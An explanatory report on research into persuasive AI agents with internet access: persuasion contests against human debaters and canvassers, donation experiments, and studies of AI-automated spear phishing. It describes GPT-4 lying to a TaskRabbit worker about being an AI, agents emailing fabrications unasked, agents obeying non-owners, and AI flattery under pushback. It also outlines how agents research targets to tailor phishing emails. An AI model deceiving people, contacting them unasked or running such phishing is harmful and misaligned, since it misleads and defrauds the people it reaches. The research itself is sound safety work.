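# Persuasive AI agents with internet access: influence operations, unintended actions and how to test for them

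## What fluency, persuasion and internet access each add

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In recent years developers have connected them to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and let them take many steps towards a goal before a person checks their work. A model that works this way is called an agent. Agents write software, fill in forms and answer mail. They can also write to strangers, which worries people who study fraud, propaganda and AI safety, because a program that argues well and sends its own messages could deceive people on someone's orders or, less obviously, without anyone telling it to.

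Discussion of the danger tends to run together fluency, persuasion and internet access. They are different things, and each can exist without the others.

Language models have been fluent for years, meaning their text passes for a competent person's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, testers concluded before GPT-4's release in 2023 that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. But the testers were judging the writing as experts, not as the people it was meant to persuade.

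Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do, so only measurements on people can establish it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation, and rate it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. For example, if agreement averages 58 after the persuasive conversation and 50 after the neutral one, the effect is 8 percentage points. AI systems have outperformed champion debaters on this measure by four to six points. The control chat is fluent without being persuasive, since its prose is just as smooth but isn't meant to change anyone's views. A photograph can also persuade without any text.

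Some models with internet access can only search and summarise the results. Others can also post, submit forms or send email, and an agent that holds accounts can return the next day under the same name and read the replies. None of this requires good prose. Tang and Saadé (2026) note in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that trading bots and ad-buying platforms have long acted online within limits their operators set in advance. They argue that agents differ because the model chooses the tools and works out the intermediate steps as it goes.

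### The agent loop, on a park clean-up

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this cycle in the AI Village, an experiment in which the charity AI Digest gives a group of agents their own computers, email accounts and a goal to pursue. A program sends the model a prompt containing the goal, a list of tools, the agent's own notes and a record of what has just happened. The model selects a tool and an action, such as clicking at a point, typing text or sending a message. The program carries out the action, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt. Because prompt length is limited, about every 40 actions the program tells the agent to write down whatever it will need later, and those notes are most of what it carries forward.

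AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes how AI agents pursued that goal in February 2026. A Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The agents searched public complaint data for New York and San Francisco and chose one park in each city. Their formal requests for human helpers got no replies, so they published articles about why parks get dirty, which worked better. One volunteer wrote that an article had caught their attention, and an outside supporter offered to spread the word on Tumblr.

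The agents then emailed confirmations to the people who signed up, but filters quarantined many of the messages. San Francisco's parks department replied that it needed three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the San Francisco event and concentrated on the Bronx. They also discovered that their documents gave the wrong address, which would have sent volunteers to a park three miles away, and they corrected it in dozens of files. By the end of the week, 13 people had signed up.

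The agents searched, found people, wrote to them, read the replies and changed their plan, though they lost hours to a Google form and several times wrongly believed they had fixed bugs. The same steps could serve a harmful goal, such as collecting passwords from a company's staff, if the opening instruction were different and the model did not refuse it.

### What the combination changes

Unlike a text generator on its own, an agent that is fluent, persuasive and online can research its target, contact them, speak under an identity, adapt the dialogue as it goes, and take an action at the end.

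In 2023, OpenAI's testers tried using GPT-4 for social engineering, which means deceiving people to get past security barriers. The model struggled to list targets and to include recent information in phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. But when a tester gave it background on a target, it drafted realistic messages. An agent with a browser can look for that background itself.

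Internet access lets an agent seek out an audience through email and social media, whereas a chatbot has to wait for someone to open the chat. In persuasion experiments, researchers recruit and pay the audience. Having email and social media accounts doesn't guarantee that anyone listens. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that when AI Village agents organised a story-reading in San Francisco in June 2025, they aimed for 100 guests and got 23. They sent eight emails between them in 26 days of searching for a venue.

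Every message also needs a sender. An account supplies a name and, after a while, a history, and an operator who wants to hide can use it to build a persona, an invented identity behind which a person or an agent acts. Even without a persona, an agent may go unrecognized. Most of the widely used agents that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers do not disclose by default, to their users or to third parties, that they are AI, so someone who receives an email from one may have no way to tell. Tang and Saadé add that an agent working across many systems may not correspond clearly to any one human operator, which also makes the sender hard to trace. However, in 2025 websites still blocked the AI Village agents from many accounts by requiring phone numbers and CAPTCHAs (picture puzzles used to keep automated programs out).

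Talking with an AI model usually changes people's beliefs more often than static text does, but not on every topic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over static cards that argued for one side. The conversation changed beliefs more often than the cards did on public policy and investment choices. On health supplements the results were mixed, and a model without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards. It is also unclear how much it helps to tailor the dialogue to the person. Of the earlier experiments the paper reviews, one found that messages fitted to a psychological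 profile worked significantly better, and another found only small effects. If the effects are small, an agent's research may help it more with choosing the right person and sounding plausible than with sharpening the argument.

It is easy to overlook what internet access adds because most experiments end when participants record their answer on a slider. A few go further: Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus, and Hackenburg and colleagues ended one study with real donations to Save the Children. In all of these experiments, the person takes the final step without the model. An agent can send the link, wait for the person to complete the form, log in with the password it has just obtained and make the payment. Persuasion is then one step in a longer task, and the agent may succeed if the person clicks, even if they haven't changed their mind.

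### Who wanted it, and how often it happens

It is important to distinguish misuse, where a person uses an agent to deceive, from unintended action, where an agent pursuing an ordinary task does something harmful that nobody asked for. The AI Village also produced a mild case of unintended action. Over two weeks, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the majority contained factual errors or fabrications. AI Digest declined to call them lies because nobody knows what the models intended. The agents now need human approval before contacting people who have not written to them first. Binksmith attributes this rule to the agents' habit of overestimating how much recipients would value hearing from them.

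Misuse and unintended action can overlap. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, includes agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and so gave them access they should not have had. Those people were misusing the agents, and the agents were also doing something their owners never intended. Banning accounts and prosecuting fraudsters can deter people from misuse, but does nothing about an agent whose operator had no bad intentions. That problem requires better training and tighter permissions.

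A model's capability (what it can do when it tries) also differs from its propensity (how often it does so unasked). Akbulut and colleagues measured something close to both by using another language model to count manipulative cues in the public policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. When instructed to use such cues, the model included at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. The lower figure is not quite a natural rate, because the model still had a covert goal of winning the participant over, though its instructions left the method open and told it not to deceive.

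On public policy, the two versions of the model changed minds at rates that did not differ significantly, even though one used more manipulative cues. Counting manipulative phrases therefore cannot replace measuring their effect.

Models can also try to persuade people without any covert goal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to correct a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more persuasion techniques the model used, including flattery. Only the consultants were exposed to this, but a similar tendency in an agent with an email account would reach people who never chose to talk to a machine.

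### The worker and the CAPTCHA, 2023

A test of GPT-4 made these questions famous. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that wanted to know whether it could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. In OpenAI's account of one test, which is only a few lines long, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to have him solve a CAPTCHA. He asked, apparently half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. He then supplied the answer.

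The Center's evaluations team, ARC Evals, later released the transcript as *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that people were heavily involved. The researchers set the task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, and told the model that it could not solve them itself. They supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown), an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher clicked and typed as the model directed and described the screen to it in text.

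The worker opened the account without trouble, but logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. The model mistakenly proposed delegating the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted that proposal and wrote new reasoning, which noted that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. Following this reasoning, the model sent the worker a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle. When the site showed a second puzzle, he asked his question.

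The model composed the excuse itself. The researcher typed it into the chat on the model's command, and the transcript shows no instruction to deny being an AI. However, ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its opening prompt, and giving the model a false name already encourages some concealment. The worker accepted the lie and sent the solution, but the model first gave him five stars, a kind review and a 10% tip, and the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time it submitted his answer. The researcher did not want to bother him again and ended the test.

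This is solid but narrow evidence of capability. It shows that in 2023 a language model could invent a plausible lie when it needed one, and that a real person acted on it. It is not evidence about the model's propensity to lie. OpenAI warned that the examples in its system card were cherry-picked, and a rate can't be estimated from a single run in which a researcher operated the browser and gave a hint at the critical point. The episode also didn't show that the model could operate alone, since the Center found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. Since then, agents have affected real people without anyone operating the browser for them or suggesting what to do next, including one that deceived a software maintainer during a British government test.

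## AI systems against trained human persuaders

The TaskRabbit worker accepted one lie in one conversation, but researchers need thousands of conversations, some of them held by skilled people, to find out whether models persuade better than skilled people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and humans. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the studies' results differed widely, and that most of the variation came from the choice of model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average of such varied results is a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model can be in live conversation.

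Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) compared recent models with increasingly skilled and prepared human persuaders. The models were more persuasive each time until the researchers slowed one down.

### How the contest worked

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Altogether, 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations, some with AI systems and some with one of 295 human persuaders. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a comparison that happens to look good.

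The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide or raising the state pension age. Each participant gave one policy three ratings from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a persuader, and the average of the three was their attitude score. A web application matched participants with persuaders at random, and the conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes and six turns. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

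Researchers call the control group's neutral chat an active control because the group does everything the other participants do except hear the argument. Answers drift when people see a question twice, and 15 minutes of pleasant chat might make anyone more agreeable. These effects would also occur in the control group, so comparing the groups removes them.

To compare AI and human persuaders, the researchers used a statistical model that predicts each final attitude from the participant's starting attitude, the issue, the kind of partner they had and the number of conversations they had already held. The model also has a separate term for each persuader and each participant. Without the persuader terms, it would count a hundred conversations held by one gifted debater as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

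The study used four groups of human persuaders. The least prepared were ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The second group had won a four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers held separately. The third group were debaters who had competed at world championships, and the fourth were professional canvassers, who approach strangers for a living. The experts could research the issues in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

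| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited from Prolific | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK firm, with the issues seven days ahead and pay of £140 an hour | 5.9 |

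AI's lead of five or six points on a 100-point scale is large relative to the effect the humans had. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points compared with the control group. AI moved them 5.9 points further, for a total effect nearly twice as large.

Skill clearly helped, since the lead over debaters was little more than half the lead over random laypeople. Experience of a different kind seems to have helped less. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career and still trailed by more than the debaters did, perhaps because canvassers normally talk to people and don't type to them. (They also took part in a separate experiment, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable.)

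The researchers checked whether dropout or fatigue could explain AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants left before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, people left less often when they had an AI partner, so the groups that remained might have differed. The researchers calculated Lee bounds by dropping the surplus answers from the group with less dropout, in the ways most and least favourable to AI. AI's lead stayed above zero even in the worst case. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results did not decline as they went on, so fatigue doesn't explain the gap either.

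The design of the chat window is a more serious limitation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Someone working for a real campaign would have a file of prepared answers to paste in. The researchers acknowledge that the restriction may have slowed the humans down, and the second experiment suggests that the humans were at a disadvantage because they were slower.

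### Coaching the debaters, then slowing the AI

In the second experiment, AI still beat the debaters after they received a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments. It gave them their first feedback on how persuasive they were.

Then the researchers handicapped the AI. They held it to the debaters' average message length from the first experiment, about 51 words, and delayed its replies so that they took about 92 seconds, as the debaters' had. The delay was easy, but the length was not, because models given a word limit only loosely follow it. Some consistently wrote too much and others too little. So the researchers corrected the limit every day:

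$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations collected by day $t$, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far, and $\ell_t$ is the new target. For example, suppose a quarter of the conversations are done and the model has averaged 60 words when it should have averaged 51. The new target is (51 − 0.25 × 60) / 0.75, which is 48 words. If the model averages 48 words over the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

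Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from throughput, or how much a persuader writes in a given time. A debater might know a better argument than the model does, but can type only a limited number of arguments in 14 minutes.

Three further findings fit this explanation. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also changed how participants rated their partner: scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, whereas feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only six or seven. And across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers added the number of claims to their model, it no longer made a detectable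 difference whether the persuader was an AI. (They used the logarithm, so that going from 10 claims to 20 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.)

The 89% needs careful interpretation because it describes averages for whole conditions, which are much less noisy than individual conversations, and because conditions with many claims differ in other ways too. The slowed-down AI is better evidence because the researchers changed how the AI behaved and measured the result. But they shortened its messages and slowed its replies at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A tie also doesn't prove that the two sides were exactly equal.

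### Are more facts better, or only the right ones?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested shorter AI messages on a different kind of belief, conspiracy theories, in *Just the Facts*. If an AI's persuasiveness depended only on how much it wrote, shortening its messages should always make it less persuasive. Across two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A GPT model then argued against it. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points on average.

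The researchers then removed one element of the model's approach at a time. When they told it to persuade as briefly as it could, it wrote 588 words per conversation, down from 1,226. Confidence still fell by 13.8 points, so brevity didn't appear to make the model less persuasive. When they told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, confidence fell by 11.6 points. But when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

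There are two reasons to think this finding is compatible with the throughput explanation, even though it suggests that a debater's shorter messages should not be a handicap if half the words persuade as well. First, halving the words removed only a third of the factual claims, from about 26 to about 18, while the limits on the AI in the British experiment removed two thirds. Second, the experiment that halved the words could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, so it might well have missed a modest loss from brevity.

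The subject may also matter. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, so a single fact that contradicts the believer's main evidence might produce most of the change in belief. Whether to raise the pension age is a trade-off that no single fact settles, so a longer list of considerations may help. Costello and colleagues think that humans might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. On that view, supplying many facts quickly helps because it brings relevant ones into the conversation, and a model that produced 37 irrelevant facts would gain little.

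Another limitation is that the model told many more stories and appealed more to empathy in the condition without facts. The experiment therefore compares facts with stories, rather than isolating the effect of removing facts.

### Training and prompts matter more than size

Throughput had already emerged as an explanation a year earlier, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Hackenburg's team wanted to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another, so they had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, with no human persuaders involved. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points on the same kind of 0–100 measure.

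With training held constant, larger models were more persuasive, but making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, more than twice that gain. The researchers attribute the difference between the two versions to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

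The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate conversations that had worked, but made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness. In the other, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for open-source models that had previously received only general conversational training, but only 0.8 for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

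The second method could help people misuse AI, because it made a small open-source Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer can refuse to let its own model run a propaganda campaign, but it can't control a model that somebody has downloaded and altered. The people behind such a campaign would still need persuasion data to train the model. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because outsiders could use them for this training.

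Prompting was the other strong influence on persuasiveness. The team compared eight instructions, which drew on techniques such as moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out people's experiences at length). The most effective instruction told the model to use facts and evidence. It also produced the largest number of factual claims, and across all conditions the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The 2026 team therefore gave its models the same instruction for the contests over policy.

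An independent test found that telling a model to use facts and evidence doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, surveyed 19,145 people about immigration and the minimum wage, and copied the facts-and-evidence prompt word for word in their first experiment. Averaged over four models, the prompt did no better than a plain request to persuade. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly but hurt GPT-4.1, whose effect on the share of people expressing support fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. These figures measure changes in the share of people who expressed support, so they can't be compared directly with points on a 0–100 scale.

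The same experiment gives some independent support to the main result. On immigration, the AI conversations raised support by 20.3 points, while a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker, because a technical fault left the human video blank and Chen and colleagues had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier study. Even the immigration comparison doesn't replicate the debating contest, because a short video can't respond to the viewer and takes much less time than a seven-turn conversation in which the chatbot writes about 600 words. It does show that conversation with these models is more persuasive than a kind of video that campaigns pay for.

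Newer models may make more factual claims without being asked to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 study's persuasion prompt and 60 of its policy stances, and counted 2.01 factual claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier figure. The most likely reason is the newer model, although nobody ran the older and newer models side by side.

### What happens to accuracy

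Factual claims persuade people, at least in text conversations, but not all of them are accurate. In the 2025 study, a model with web access checked 466,769 claims and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Accuracy fell where persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version but 12.5 points less accurate. Training with the reward model lowered accuracy by another 2.2 points.

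The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The persuasive effect would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, or to 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Such an AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

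The evidence suggests that lying did not make the models more persuasive. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it didn't become more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The false claims were more likely a by-product of volume, because a model pushed to produce many facts soon runs out of accurate ones.

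If so, a more knowledgeable model might be just as persuasive without the errors. The 2026 contest weakly supports this: some of its models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A persuader could also mislead by choosing only true facts that favour one side, which fact-checking would not catch.

### Personalisation adds less than people fear

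Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 study, where the average effect was 9.4 points. Training, prompting and scale each added more. Much of the alarm about AI propaganda nevertheless concerns messages tailored to each reader's personality, income or politics.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it received demographic information about its opponent, and large studies in which such targeting added little to a strong general prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written appeals for donations in two experiments. Personalised appeals raised more money than general ones only in the second, and appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones in both.

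That last finding is a problem for anyone who wants to personalise messages on a large scale. An agent that infers a stranger's age or politics from their posts will sometimes guess wrong, and a message based on a wrong guess is less persuasive than one that isn't personalised. If right guesses gain only half a point, the agent may do better with a good general message.

A model can also tailor its arguments to what a person says in the conversation. Costello and colleagues' model did this without a profile, by answering the particular reasons each participant gave for their belief. Even a single message written this way retained about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. So who the model is talking to may still matter, even though personalisation produced only a small average gain in the 2025 study. A model that reads what someone writes probably already has most of the information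 it needs, so knowing their age and income would add little.

### Pennies for Save the Children

Moving a slider is easier than giving away money, so participants in the fourth experiment of the 2026 study each received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children.

The researchers chose Save the Children to give the humans a good chance. Their 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

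In the November 2026 version of the paper, participants who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's increase was more than three times the canvassers', a difference of 14.7 pence. In the first version, from June, the increases were 6.4 and 17.2 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence, so some commentary still describes the AI as "nearly" three times as effective. Both ratios compare increases over the control group, not total donations.

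This experiment had no slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether throughput explains the AI's advantage here too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and in which a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. In the June version's analysis, participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers measured, including six that the prompt hadn't asked for, so the AI may have been better at several things.

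In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the study substantially overstates this result, because the canvassers were raising fractions of a pound and larger decisions might work differently. This is a fair objection to any claim about fundraising in general. The money was also a bonus that participants had only just received, so giving it away wasn't much of a sacrifice. The study's authors agree that the stakes were low and suggest testing large or recurring donations and votes next.

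Linch estimates that AI persuasion today, broadly defined, lies somewhere between the level of the median person and that of the median professional. This estimate differs from the experimental results because it covers a wider range of abilities, including relationship-building, mass persuasion, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to contrived experiments. A model could beat a champion debater in a 14-minute text chat and still be worse than an ordinary salesperson at winning over a customer across six months. Linch notes that experiments may also understate what models can do, since ethical and practical limits stop researchers from drawing out their full ability.

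### Paid attention, typed words

Participants in the policy contests earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to talk. Tadepalli calls this persuasion on easy mode: people volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The authors accept part of this. They write that people who would not choose such a conversation may respond differently, and that a quarter of an hour of sustained engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. (In the 2026 American midterms, few voters replied to one campaign's chatbots at all.)

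Participants earned the same whoever they talked to, so payment alone can't explain why AI beat the humans. But it may have favoured the AI indirectly, because AI's lead depended on long messages and paid participants are likely to read those to the end. Someone on a bus reading a text from a stranger might stop after the first line, and then the debater's 51 words could be an advantage.

The restriction to text raises a similar doubt. People speak much faster than they type, and an AI can't usefully talk faster than its listener can follow. If throughput explains AI's lead, the lead should shrink in spoken conversation, which researchers could test directly. The authors accept that humans might do better by voice or face to face, where rapport counts for more, but they cite recent large studies that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messaging, and no gain from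 adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. Neither study compared AI and human speakers, so neither shows whether AI would keep its lead in speech.

Models can also persuade through speech or animated characters, though neither of the two studies described here compared them with human persuaders. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a model that replied aloud changed people's views more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part and they could read a transcript as they listened. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people who talked with an animated AI character, in one version a beluga whale, chose more sustainable products straight afterwards than people who had a text-only chat.

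The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked with. The authors accept that AI's lead may not extend to people who are already trusted, such as a doctor writing to a patient or a friend writing to a friend. Experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians might also do better than debaters.

### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments on persuasion measure only the immediate effect, and those with a follow-up have produced conflicting results about how much of it lasts. A political campaign gains little from changing someone's answer right after a conversation if it has changed back by election day.

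The most durable effects were on belief in conspiracy theories. Linch cites an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced this belief by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team, part of the effect on political attitudes persisted after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. But that experiment had only about fifty participants, and the difference at two weeks was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers.

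Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the debaters' experiments and about five months after the canvassers'. Participants answered the policy questions again, and those from the donation experiment received another £1 and chose how much of it to give. The effects on attitudes had decayed substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results, although researchers do not usually go looking for disappointing findings.

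The difference between conspiracy theories and policy may again depend on what people learn. It is hard to go back to relying on a piece of evidence after discovering it was false, whereas someone who hears twelve good arguments for a higher pension age will forget most of them and keep hearing arguments from the other side. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

No experiment has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or build up the effect. The answer matters a great deal for propaganda, which has to keep opinions changed for months, but much less for fraud, where the victim only needs to believe the story until the payment goes through.

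## Phishing and scams by agents that research their targets

Most phishing emails go out in identical copies to large numbers of people, many of whom have learned to recognise them. In spear phishing, the attacker finds out about a person's employer, current work and colleagues, then writes an email that fits those details. This used to take a person's time, but an agent with a web browser can do both the research and the writing.

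In the political experiments, knowing who the listener was barely strengthened the argument. Personal details do a different job in fraud, where they make a stranger's message look like one the recipient might have expected. Researchers ordered all the deceptions in the studies below, so the results show what agents can do when people misuse them. (The agent that emailed software developers unasked is a separate case.)

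### The 2024 experiment

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared an automated phishing tool with human experts. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and asked for their affiliation and field of work. An agent running on GPT-4o then searched the web for each target, usually reading two to five sources, and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4% it profiled somebody else.

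The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. Of those who received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct before sending. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same rates.

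The AI's tie with the experts doesn't show that it can match people who research their targets, because the experts didn't research anyone. They wrote one email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to their whole group. The AI therefore did as well as a good mass email sent to a narrow audience. The groups were also so small that one more click would have changed a group's click rate by about four percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the experts. But the gap between tailored emails and spam is too large to be due to chance.

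The difference in cost was much clearer. The automated emails cost about four cents each. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, spending about 34 minutes on each, mostly on research.

### A field study of 7,741 university staff

In a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested the staff of a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only email addresses, the system found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small open-weight models running on the team's own machines wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote another 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email written by a person or a model.

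| Email | Clicks in 2024, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in 2026, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

In this study the human clearly beat the AI. The result probably differs from 2024 partly because the human researched each recipient this time. The models also differed, with the 2024 team using leading commercial ones and the 2026 team deliberately choosing small ones that an attacker could run privately. Neither study tested a leading model against a person who had researched every target, so it is still unclear which would win.

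Data from Czybik and colleagues suggest that, among comparable people, AI tailoring less than doubles the click rate of generic phishing. They write that it almost triples the rate, but most of their generic emails went to people with no public information, who seem to click less often on anything. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and their click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across the subgroups.

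Tailoring also worked worst on the people with the most public information. Of these people, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email, compared with 5.3% and 5.6% for the generic ones. Among people with less public information, the tailored rate was over 12%. In the study, models with more material reworded it more freely, which may have lost or distorted the details that make an email believable. People with a large public presence may also be more wary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails.

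*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the models were simple and the staff had been warned and had received security training. That is plausible for the click rate of emails that reach an inbox. However, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal can't arrange.

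### Details that fit and details that don't

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested which personal details make phishing emails more persuasive. They had 180 American workers describe their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. When the emails drew only on the participants' employer, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding their name, job title and responsibilities made no clear difference, but also including a coworker and a shared project raised the figure to 43.0%.

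Participants knew that every email was fake and no link worked, so these results show only what they said they would do. When they explained their choices, they often mentioned mistakes in the emails. One participant, who had never written a lesson plan, received a request to bring some. Others wondered why a message had come by email when a colleague would have called or used Microsoft Teams. An agent working from search results is likely to make more such mistakes than a model working from people's own descriptions of their jobs.

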